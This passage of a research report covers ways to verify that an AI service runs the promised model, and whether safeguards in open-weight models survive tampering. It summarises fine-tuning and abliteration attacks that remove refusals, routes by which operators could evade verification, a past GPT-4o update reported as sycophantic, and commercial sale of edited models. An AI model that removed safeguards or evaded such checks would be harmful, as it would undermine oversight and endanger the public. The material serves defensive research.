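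*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hashes with commitments to polynomials in several variables. These commitments keep the activations in their natural grid and shorten the proofs. The operator commits to the residual stream after every layer. Once the verifier has the root, it picks some layers, favouring those where tampering is likely to change the output most, and samples entries from them. The verifier needs the model's weights to repeat the arithmetic, but it doesn't need a GPU.

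On Llama 2 13B, an answer took 10.165 seconds. The operator's extra work took 98.6 milliseconds, or 0.97% of that time, and the verifier's work took 12 milliseconds, or 0.12%. Baser and colleagues' method detected 96% of attacks, and TOPLOC detected 83%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TOPLOC, because Baser and colleagues designed many of the attacks to leave the last layer's largest activations almost unchanged.

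The guarantee is a probability. Suppose the verifier selects a tampered layer with probability p, a share ρ of that layer's entries is wrong, and the verifier samples k entries. Leaving aside a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography, it accepts the false record with a probability of at most

1 − p[1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ]

If a fraction ρ = 0.01 of a layer's values are wrong, and a verifier checks that layer with probability p = 0.5 by sampling k = 100 values, the error goes undetected with a probability of about 0.68. Raising k to 500 lowers this to about 0.50, and a larger sample can't lower it further because the verifier skips the layer half the time. This limit matters for steering because a vector added at one layer makes only that layer's arithmetic wrong.

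If the verifier always checks the same layers, an operator who knows which ones could tamper with the others and never be caught, though only 4% of such attacks changed the output. When the verifier chose layers at random, 20% of attacks escaped detection, and 11% of attacks both escaped detection and changed the output.

The guarantee also doesn't cover errors within the rounding tolerance. It depends on a one-time setup that produces secret numbers, which somebody must then destroy. Anyone who kept these numbers could open a commitment to false values. A commitment by itself also doesn't show where the committed numbers came from.

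### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof can cover the whole computation instead of a sample. The operator proves that a particular model produced this answer from this prompt, and the verifier can check the proof without having the weights or rerunning the model. If the proof also reveals nothing about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

One wrong number among billions is enough to make such a proof fail, because different polynomials agree at relatively few points. To check that two lists of a million numbers are equal, a verifier can treat each list as the coefficients of a polynomial. If the lists differ anywhere, the two polynomials agree at fewer than a million points. If the verifier compares them at one point picked at random from 2¹²⁴ possibilities, about the number that one recent system uses for many of its checks, the probability of accepting unequal lists is below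 2⁻¹⁰⁴. Proof systems turn the model's arithmetic into equations and test them together in this way.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes that system. The system first replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixed rounding rules, so there are no harmless differences to tolerate. One GPU made a proof for Qwen2.5-32B and 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. If customers demanded proofs for a random 1% of requests, the operator would spend about 41–50% as much time on proofs as on answers.

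Sable checks every token and the random sampling. But the operator must serve the whole-number version of the model, whose perplexity is 8.3% higher than that of the 16-bit version. The proof is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to verify on one processor core. It is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so the system suits auditors of open-weight models.

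Anthropic's FlashProve, as Solberg describes it, hides the weights. It handles a model with 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion of which are used for each token, and proves about 111 tokens per second on one GPU when it processes 24 windows of text together. By default, each proof checks a single token. An optional setting checks every token of an answer, but the test is looser than checking that each token was the most probable. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling.

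These are large improvements over an earlier system, zkLLM, which took 388 seconds for Llama 2 7B, as measured in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. Proving time still varies enormously with the design and the hardware. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that a proof for GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, took almost nine minutes on ordinary processors for 16 tokens. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove answers from a service that keeps its normal software and arithmetic. One such proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

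Companies have begun to sell zero-knowledge proofs of inference. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the start-up Attestable launched in August 2026 with a limit of 16,000 tokens and whole-number arithmetic for the model's largest operations.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, often called an enclave, that the machine's owner can't normally read or change. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key. At start-up, the hardware hashes the software it loads, typically the firmware, the operating system and the serving program, to produce a measurement. In a process called attestation, the chip signs the measurement together with a random number from the customer, which shows that the signature is new. If the measurement matches that of software the customer trusts, the customer sends prompts encrypted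 so that only the measured program can decrypt them.

The measurement covers the weights only if the system includes them, or if the measured program refuses to load weights with the wrong hash. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), a survey from May, describes NVIDIA's H100 and Blackwell GPUs as the practical way to use attestation for AI. It also mentions a product from the company Tinfoil that ties the enclave's measurement to a commitment to the weights.

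The model's memory can change after start-up without changing the measurement. The measured program may load a steering plugin or have a flaw that gives an outsider access, like the ones in Triton. The attestation report would still be valid, and it doesn't describe the activations. Attestation is therefore good evidence of which program started, but weaker evidence of what that program is doing a week later.

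Customers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the physical security of the building where the chip runs. Researchers have broken some implementations using physical access to the hardware, which a dishonest operator also has, and in some cases they extracted the keys that sign the reports.

### How the methods compare

A customer could also send test questions whose answers change easily when someone tampers with the model. But in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) found with image classifiers that such questions can be easier for a dishonest operator to recognise.

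For an open-weight model, token replay seems the best starting point, because it takes little compute and also detects rewritten text. For a closed model, the customer has to choose between a proof that takes a lot of compute and trusting a chip. Every method in the table compares the service with a reference, so none of them would detect a backdoor in the reference weights.

| Method | What the customer must trust | Does the verifier need the weights? | Cost | Tampering it can detect |
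|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation replay (TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR) | The verifier's copy of the model, and the operator's account of how it wrote the text | Yes | One fast pass per checked answer, plus a few bytes per token | Changes to the model or prompt, if the operator records the activations honestly |
| Token replay (Token-DiFR) | The verifier's copy of the model | Yes, and control of the seed | One fast pass per checked answer, with thousands of tokens for subtle changes | Changes to the model, prompt or sampling, and rewritten text |
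| TensorCommitments | The one-time setup | Yes, but no GPU | 0.97% extra for the operator and 0.12% for the verifier | Errors above the tolerance in the sampled layers |
| Full proof (Sable) | The cryptography, and the commitment to the right weights | No | 41–50 times the cost of the answer | Any departure from the agreed calculation |
| Hardware attestation | The chip's manufacturer, the measured software and the site's physical security | No | Usually little per request | A changed program at start-up, and changed weights if the system measures them |

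## Can safeguards survive in weights that anyone may edit?

An attacker who runs the model can bypass integrity checks, rollback and external filters, which leaves only the defenses the developer built into the weights before publishing them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) concludes that there are few ways to defend open-weight models and many ways to compromise them.

Most developers who want safeguards to survive weight edits try either to train refusals that persist through the edits or to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that it has little to reveal once its refusals are gone. Under a more recent proposal, developers would assume that attackers will remove the refusals and try to make the answers they then get unreliable.

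### Scoring the harm

A model that has stopped refusing may still be of little use to an attacker. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published prompt attack on GPT-4 with a claimed success rate of 43%, and found that the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They then built StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests with a method for scoring the answers. A language model judges whether each answer is a refusal (1) or not (0), and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling the two ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

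score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness gets (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. A refusal gets 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales.

Souly and colleagues compared several scoring methods with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated the harm by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01. Much of the difference arose because prompt attacks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable.

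The grader rates how convincing an answer is without checking whether it is true, so a fluent wrong answer can score as well as a correct one. The grader must also give the higher rating when in doubt, under the grading instructions reproduced in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026).

### Nine attacks on 21 models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) uses StrongREJECT to measure how well open-weight models resist tampering. It tests 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with published defenses. The attacker has full access to the weights and activations.

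Eight of the nine attacks fine-tune the model. Two use harmless data, as a developer might when adapting a model to a new task. Three use harmful examples, and another three, called jailbreak-tuning, combine harmful examples with features of known prompt attacks. The ninth disturbs the model's internal representations while the model runs, without changing its weights.

The result of fine-tuning depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate, which determines how far each step changes the weights. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran an automated search of 40 trials for each pair of model and attack, and kept the trial with the highest StrongREJECT score. They only considered trials where the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, so a model that starts at 45% must still reach 40.5%.

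Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective attack was usually one form of jailbreak-tuning, which averaged 0.84 across all the models. The other fine-tuning attacks with harmful data were close behind, at 0.76 to 0.82. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores.

Without the limit on lost ability, the search can select a model that complies with every request but has little knowledge left. In one case, Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. Hossain and colleagues doubt that such a model would give an attacker much practical help. The limit may make the results conservative, because MMLU-Pro covers many subjects and an attacker interested in chemistry might not mind if the model did worse in law and history.

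Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B had a harmfulness score of 0.86 and Llama 3 70B had 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models from the same families. Training a raw model to be an assistant didn't consistently help either. It slightly lowered the scores of tampered Qwen3 models but raised those of tampered Llama 3 models, apparently because the Llama assistants wrote better answers to harmful requests.

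The attack on internal representations was comparatively mild on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. This is weak evidence that activations are a poor target, because the nine attacks did not include removing the refusal direction, a method Arditi and colleagues had found very effective. The difference also matters little to people who run the model themselves, since they can fine-tune it instead.

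### Training against simulated attacks

Of the five published defenses in this test, Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, lowered the worst-case score the most. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed it by simulating the attacker during training. Each round has three steps:

1. Starting from the current weights θ, the program fine-tunes the model for 64 steps as an attacker would. This gives attacked weights θ′ = θ + d, where d is the change made by the attack.
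2. It measures how much harmful ability the attacked model has, and calculates which small change to θ′ would reduce it.
3. It applies that change to θ instead, together with a second change that preserves the model's ordinary abilities, and discards θ′.

Over many rounds, the training looks for weights that minimise

λ₁ · L_tamper(θ + d) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

L_tamper is low when the model is still safe after an attack, averaged over several kinds of simulated attack. L_retain is low when the model to be released still predicts ordinary text well and its activations have changed little. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two goals. Although d depends on θ, the method treats it as fixed because tracing each weight's effect through 64 steps of fine-tuning would take too much computation.

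The choice of L_tamper made a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to maximize the attacker's training error, it learned to obstruct only the first few steps of the attack. Training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word in hazardous texts worked better, eventually obstructing the attack at every step.

"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested TAR on Llama 3 8B against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge related to weapons. The questions are not hazardous themselves, and guessing gives 25%.

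| Subject | Hazard-related questions: undefended | With TAR, after the attacks | Other subjects: undefended | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

The figures after the attacks are averages, which make the defense look stronger than it is, because a real attacker needs only one attack that works. Tamirisa and colleagues found that resistance varied for attacks that train a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

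TAR was much less effective at preserving refusal. After tampering, the average attack success rate on HarmBench was 64% with TAR and 73% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Hossain and colleagues found a larger loss of capability when they tested the TAR model published by Tamirisa and colleagues. Before any attack, it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, against about 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of the loss came from formatting, because the model failed to give the letter of its answer in 22% of cases, but it still scored only 0.24 under a more lenient grader. In return, the defense lowered the worst-case StrongREJECT score by 0.12.

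TAR's benefit looks larger on average than in the worst case. Over all the malicious attacks, the TAR model averaged 0.41 on a second StrongREJECT grader, against 0.76 for the undefended model. A lower average means an attacker may have to try more attacks before finding one that works, which is some protection against a person who tries once but hardly any against one who runs an automated search.

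### Claimed and tested resistance

Defenses tend to look weaker when people other than their developers test them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that papers on defenses often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps at most.

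The gap may be smaller than it sounds, because a step usually processes several examples at once. With 16 examples per step, 300 steps already use 4,800 examples. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison with both figures in steps, which makes the gap look wider.

Their own retests, however, leave little doubt that the defenses were mostly ineffective. They rebuilt seven defenses and tested each on three 8-billion-parameter models, using the original papers' recommended settings. Four of the defenses (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left the average score under malicious attack within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, yet the average after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. The rebuilt TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the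 other two.

One likely reason for the gap is that developers train against a narrow class of attacks and then test against similar ones. Casper and colleagues suggest training against a wider variety, but say that once a model has learned some kinds of knowledge, later training may not be able to remove them deeply. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that simple attacks could defeat both TAR and SEAM, which tries to make harmful fine-tuning backfire on the attacker.

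### Leaving the knowledge out

The repair experiments suggested that restoring lost knowledge takes much more training than restoring refusal. This makes it harder for an operator to repair a damaged model, but it can help a developer who wants to keep certain knowledge out of a model. An attacker has to teach the model any fact it never learned, whereas a fact that training only suppressed may still be in the weights for the attacker to recover.

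O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a safeguard could survive editing of the weights. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their filter first lets through the roughly 90% of documents that contain fewer than two terms from a list. A small language model then classifies the rest to determine which to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

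The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in the final part. Many of those documents must have been harmless, but the filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on tests of general knowledge and common sense. On questions about the filtered subjects, they did no better than chance when they judged each possible answer separately, and somewhat better when they could see all the options.

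The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best defenses added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defense that trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes harmful material.

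Attacks through the activations were surprisingly effective when the model could see all the answer options, but failed when it had to judge each one separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that these attacks improved the model's guessing without giving it any of the missing knowledge.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the text.

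How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves. Casper and colleagues add that human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their field, and that the same may be true of models. If so, a model with a search engine but little knowledge of the field would be less helpful than a knowledgeable one, though they know of no direct test of this on large models.

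Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues examined another group's models, trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. This is plausibly because a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique, but does not need any particular facts to be abusive or comply with a request.

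Teaching the models false information instead was no better. In the final part of training, O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberate errors about the filtered subjects, and this often raised the models' scores on the real questions. They suspect the documents taught the models enough of the vocabulary to guess well.

All these models were small, had no training as chat assistants, and were tested only on exam-style questions. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so it can't protect a model that already exists.

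### Making the stripped model unreliable

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusal. The method, developed at Microsoft, trains a model to give fluent but wrong answers once that happens. During training, it removes the refusal direction from the model's activations, as an attacker would, and trains the altered model on answers in which one critical detail, such as a quantity or a temperature, is false. It also trains the same weights, with the activations left intact, to keep refusing harmful requests and to answer harmless ones as before.

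Removing refusal from a model can switch on a trained behaviour. Russinovich demonstrated this harmlessly by training Qwen3-14B to produce a fixed string of text in response to certain prompts. When the refusal direction was missing during this training, the released model produced the string in 0.55% of its answers, and the same model with refusal removed produced it in 99.98%. After ordinary training, the rates were 78% for the released model and 0.14% with refusal removed.

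Russinovich then trained eight models to give false answers about chemical and biological hazards, removed their refusals afresh, and had GPT-4.1 judge whether each answer contained an error that would make the procedure fail. Seven of the eight met the criteria set in advance. In those seven, 51–90% of the answers had such an error, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in stripped models without the defense. The eighth, Qwen3.5-9B, reached only 20%, against 14% without it. These are four of the seven:

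| Stripped model | Flawed answers without the defense | Flawed answers with the defense | Requests for which 64 answers together gave a fully correct procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 90% | 8% |
| gemma-4-31B | 2% | 86% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 73% | No valid measurement |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 51% | 63% |

The defense barely lowers StrongREJECT scores. On one set of requests, the stripped Qwen3-14B scored 0.74 with the defense and 0.79 without it. But among the answers that scored at least 0.5, 98% were flawed with the defense, compared with 38% without it. A benchmark that relies on StrongREJECT would therefore rate the defense as nearly useless, even though most of the defended model's answers would fail in practice.

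One objection is that an attacker who collects many answers to the same request can sometimes work out which details are right (last column). This succeeded for most requests to Qwen3.5-27B, so the defense does little against a patient attacker. The figures are rough because they come from only 24 requests per model.

An attacker with another source of information can also undo much of the defense. When Russinovich fine-tuned the stripped Qwen3-14B on unchecked answers from a different model, the share of flawed answers fell from 83% to 30%, compared with 20% in the stripped model that never had the defense. If an undefended copy of the same model is already public, the attacker can use that instead, so the method suits only new releases.

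If somebody gets past the released model's refusals by prompting, without editing the weights, the defense's false answers don't appear. In a test on Qwen3-14B, 19% of the answers obtained this way were flawed, about the same as without the defense. This follows from the design, because an unedited model that gave false answers would also mislead ordinary users.

A wrong answer about a hazardous procedure may also be more dangerous than a correct one. Russinovich found a possible increase in hazard in 6.9% of the defended models' answers, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models. Hugging Face hosts thousands of models labelled as uncensored, and people who download a stripped model for innocent reasons could also receive confident but false answers. One model, gpt-oss-20b, made more errors about ordinary laboratory protocols even before anyone had tampered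 with it.

The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on an automated judge. A human expert who checked a sample of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts also found errors in many that the judge had passed. Correcting for this roughly halves the estimated gain, though it remains positive. Russinovich has not released any of the defended models and considers making false answers reliably safe an unsolved problem.

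### What partial resistance is worth

If a defense only makes tampering more expensive, its value depends on what the attacker has to buy, and computing time is cheap. The longest fine-tuning attack in O'Brien and colleagues' study took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost about $100 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. An attack of 100 steps would cost about $1, so resisting a hundred times as many steps adds only about $99 to the attacker's bill. The text used in the attack amounted to less than 0.1% of the tokens in the model's original training, so the attack is still far cheaper than training a new model.

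Suitable data may cost more. O'Brien and colleagues used a set of questions and documents that had cost over $200,000 to create, and they estimate that an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars, plus expert time, to collect good material. Nobody knows how much material an attacker needs, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether data would be a meaningful barrier.

Even a high cost protects little if one person can pay it for everyone. Suppose restoring the missing knowledge costs $50,000. If the attacker publishes the restored weights and 1,000 people download them, the cost is $50 per download. A defense of this kind has to deter the most capable person willing to publish, and deterring others makes little difference.

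False answers create a different kind of obstacle, because everyone who uses the stripped model has to find out which answers are right. If 19% of answers have a fatal flaw and a user can't tell which, it takes on average 1/(1 − 0.19), or about 1.2, attempts to get one that doesn't. At 90%, it takes 10. If every failed attempt wastes weeks of work and expensive materials, this may deter people whom an extra $100 of computing would not. The calculation is only an illustration, because it assumes that attempts are independent and that the user never compares answers.

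Partial resistance is more useful against people who aren't trying to defeat it. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents has no reason to search for settings that restore dangerous knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still lacked that knowledge after such training. Fine-tuning on harmless data also did less damage to a version of Llama 3 8B defended with CRL, which had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.26 afterwards, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model.

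It can also help a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers, where the company can limit the length of training and screen the data. Hossain and colleagues tested a weak attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. With settings chosen for this attack, Booster reduced the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no setting they tried brought the score below 0.82. Someone who has downloaded the weights faces no such limits and can always choose the stronger attack.

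## What does this mean for releasing weights?

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should assume that some people will run a version without its safeguards. Whether this justifies keeping the weights private depends on what that version would add beyond the models people can already get, and on what honest users would lose.

### What the developer gives up

A company that runs its own model can check prompts and answers with separate filters, identify its customers and cut off those who misuse it. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer can publish such filters along with the weights, but users can leave them out. The developer also no longer sees what people ask the model.

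Releasing weights is also irreversible, because existing copies continue to work even if the developer stops distributing the model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in this way. It published that open-weight model in August 2025, and people were soon downloading it over 3 million times a month.

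Tracing the copies is difficult too. A developer can build an identifying mark, or watermark, into the weights, but Casper and colleagues report that ordinary changes such as quantisation, fine-tuning or merging two models can make current watermarks undetectable. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights to see whether one descends from the other, but charting a whole platform like Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons.

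### Edited models in circulation

Edited models have become much more common. WYSU (2026), a US public radio station, reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker's July figure of more than 6,500 also includes models tagged "uncensored" or "heretic", so it isn't directly comparable with the May figure.

The "heretic" tag refers to Heretic, a free program that removes refusals automatically. In an investigation by the *Financial Times* and the research group Alice, summarised by the law firm Akerman, Heretic stripped the safeguards from models by Meta, Google and OpenAI in under ten minutes on an ordinary laptop. Heretic's creator counts over 3,500 models made with it, with 13 million downloads in total. The number of users is probably much lower, since one person may download many versions and automated systems often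 download the same file repeatedly.

The largest models don't fit on a laptop. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters, so its weights take up 320 GB even at 8 bits each. But customers can now rent an edited version. Gizmodo reported that a Palo Alto start-up called Abliteration launched a service built on GLM-5.3 and advertised it for hacking and testing work that other models refuse. The service launched on August 31, and Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*, reported a lower-priced version in October.

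According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), the start-up removed refusal by orthogonalisation, the kind of weight edit that Arditi and colleagues described. The service still declines to write about self-harm or the sexual abuse of children. Because the start-up runs the model itself, it could also log requests and block customers. By releasing the weights, Z.ai gave up these controls to the start-up, which has chosen to use few of them.

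Model hubs also have some control over distribution. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers, and that in early October the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". Similar models stayed up, including another edited GLM-5.3 from the same uploader. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering edited models to everyone is a different matter. A takedown is therefore most likely to stop people who lack the skill or patience to edit a model themselves, and it doesn't affect copies already downloaded.

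### How far open models trail closed ones

A new closed model usually has abilities that no open-weight model can match for some months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached a given open model's score. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out, so any such figure depends on the date as well as the model.

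The lag seems to be longer for hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models in October (*Open-weight models*). The UK's AI Security Institute tested two slightly older open models and found that the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

| Estimate | Open models | Ability | Lag |
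|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the leading US open model | General | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the leading open models since January | General | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |

These estimates use different tests, so the differences between rows may not be meaningful. They also count only closed models that the public could use, and Raschka notes that the companies may have had equally capable models in private earlier.

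### Availability and harm

The number of edited models shows how easily people can get one, but not how much harm they do with it. Tests of what the models can do are better evidence about harm. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, reports that simple techniques, including abliteration, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) gives the scores on three standard tests of refusal. The original model scored about 90% on each, and the edited one scored 3%, 2% and 12%, with no significant loss of ability.

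Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 has serious hacking ability. In its test, the model worked from Firefox security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. These experiments show that the model could help an attacker, but none involved real victims.

The evidence of harm is clearer for image generators. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that edited open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

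For language models, the evidence is harder to collect. According to Wright, Anthropic reported several attempts in September 2026 to use Claude to develop biological weapons and software for conventional weapons. Anthropic could detect these attempts because it runs the model and can examine how people use it. The developer of an open-weight model has no such records of use, so a lack of reported cases is weak evidence that there are none, and it is not evidence of widespread harm.

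A harmful answer may also be of little use. A commentary from CTC at West Point, a US centre for research on terrorism, defines uplift as what a model gives a person beyond what they could assemble from ordinary public sources. By this definition, an answer that repeats web search results gives little uplift, and confident nonsense gives none. An edited model that refuses only 2% of harmful requests could therefore give a lot of uplift or hardly any, depending on how much knowledge it contains.

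### Testing the worst version before release

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. The assumed attacker had technical expertise, suitable data and over a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is far better equipped than one who removes the refusal direction for a few dollars.

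They first trained a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests. They then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as possible in two fields.

| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Biology questions and laboratory protocols with deliberate errors, using a web browser | 264 competition puzzles, using a command line and a web browser |
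| Models for comparison | OpenAI o3, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking | OpenAI o3 |
| Result against o3 | One point better on one of four internal tests, worse on the other three, and similar on outside tests | Worse on the competition puzzles |
| Result against open models | Usually the best, often by a small margin | Not tested |

The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" risk. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get from it by clever prompting.

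The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking ability. On simulated networks, where tasks required chaining several steps together, every model failed every task unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the specially trained gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching public source code for flaws, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

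OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) presents the release decision as two questions. OpenAI asked whether attackers could raise the model to "High", and its internal safety group concluded that they could not. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, and concluded that it would not because another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most tests.

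Some limits of the study make gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other open models the same harmful training, so they compared the worst version of gpt-oss with ordinary versions of the others. Other limits make gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training dataset was fairly small, the tools were basic, and nobody tried restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had held back from pretraining.

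Holding back those texts may not have achieved much anyway. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a similar model, and the two models did about equally well on biology tests. This is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' success with filtering, because they tried to remove nearly every relevant document, and a model can still learn a fact from half of the documents that mention it.

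Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten of the most downloaded families of language models released in 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, only gpt-oss reported tests of tampered versions, and none mentioned staged release. Developers may have run tests without reporting them. The review used download figures from October 2025, so it doesn't cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 4 or Amazon's Ergo, which came out later.

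Governments have tested some open models after release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* on July 8, 2026, 22 days after the weights came out. The assessment found that the model was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February. A finding like this can warn defenders, but it comes too late to affect the release.

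### Is the added risk the right measure?

OpenAI's second question concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. If an equally capable open model is already available, withholding another one protects hardly anyone and deprives honest users of a choice. This is a good argument for releasing a model clearly weaker than GLM-5.3, as long as GLM-5.3 is also the better tool for an attacker.

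Two models with the same score may still differ in important ways, such as how easily people can run or fine-tune them. A model that matched GLM-5.3 and could run on a laptop would give many more people access to the same ability. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer GPU match the best models within a year.

Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose experts agree that open models become unacceptably dangerous at a score of 60, and the best one scores 40. If each new release scores 4 points more than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, yet the fifth release reaches 60. Wallace and colleagues warn of this pattern and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. A fixed limit would stop the fifth release, but it would be hard to agree on and would only bind developers who accepted it.

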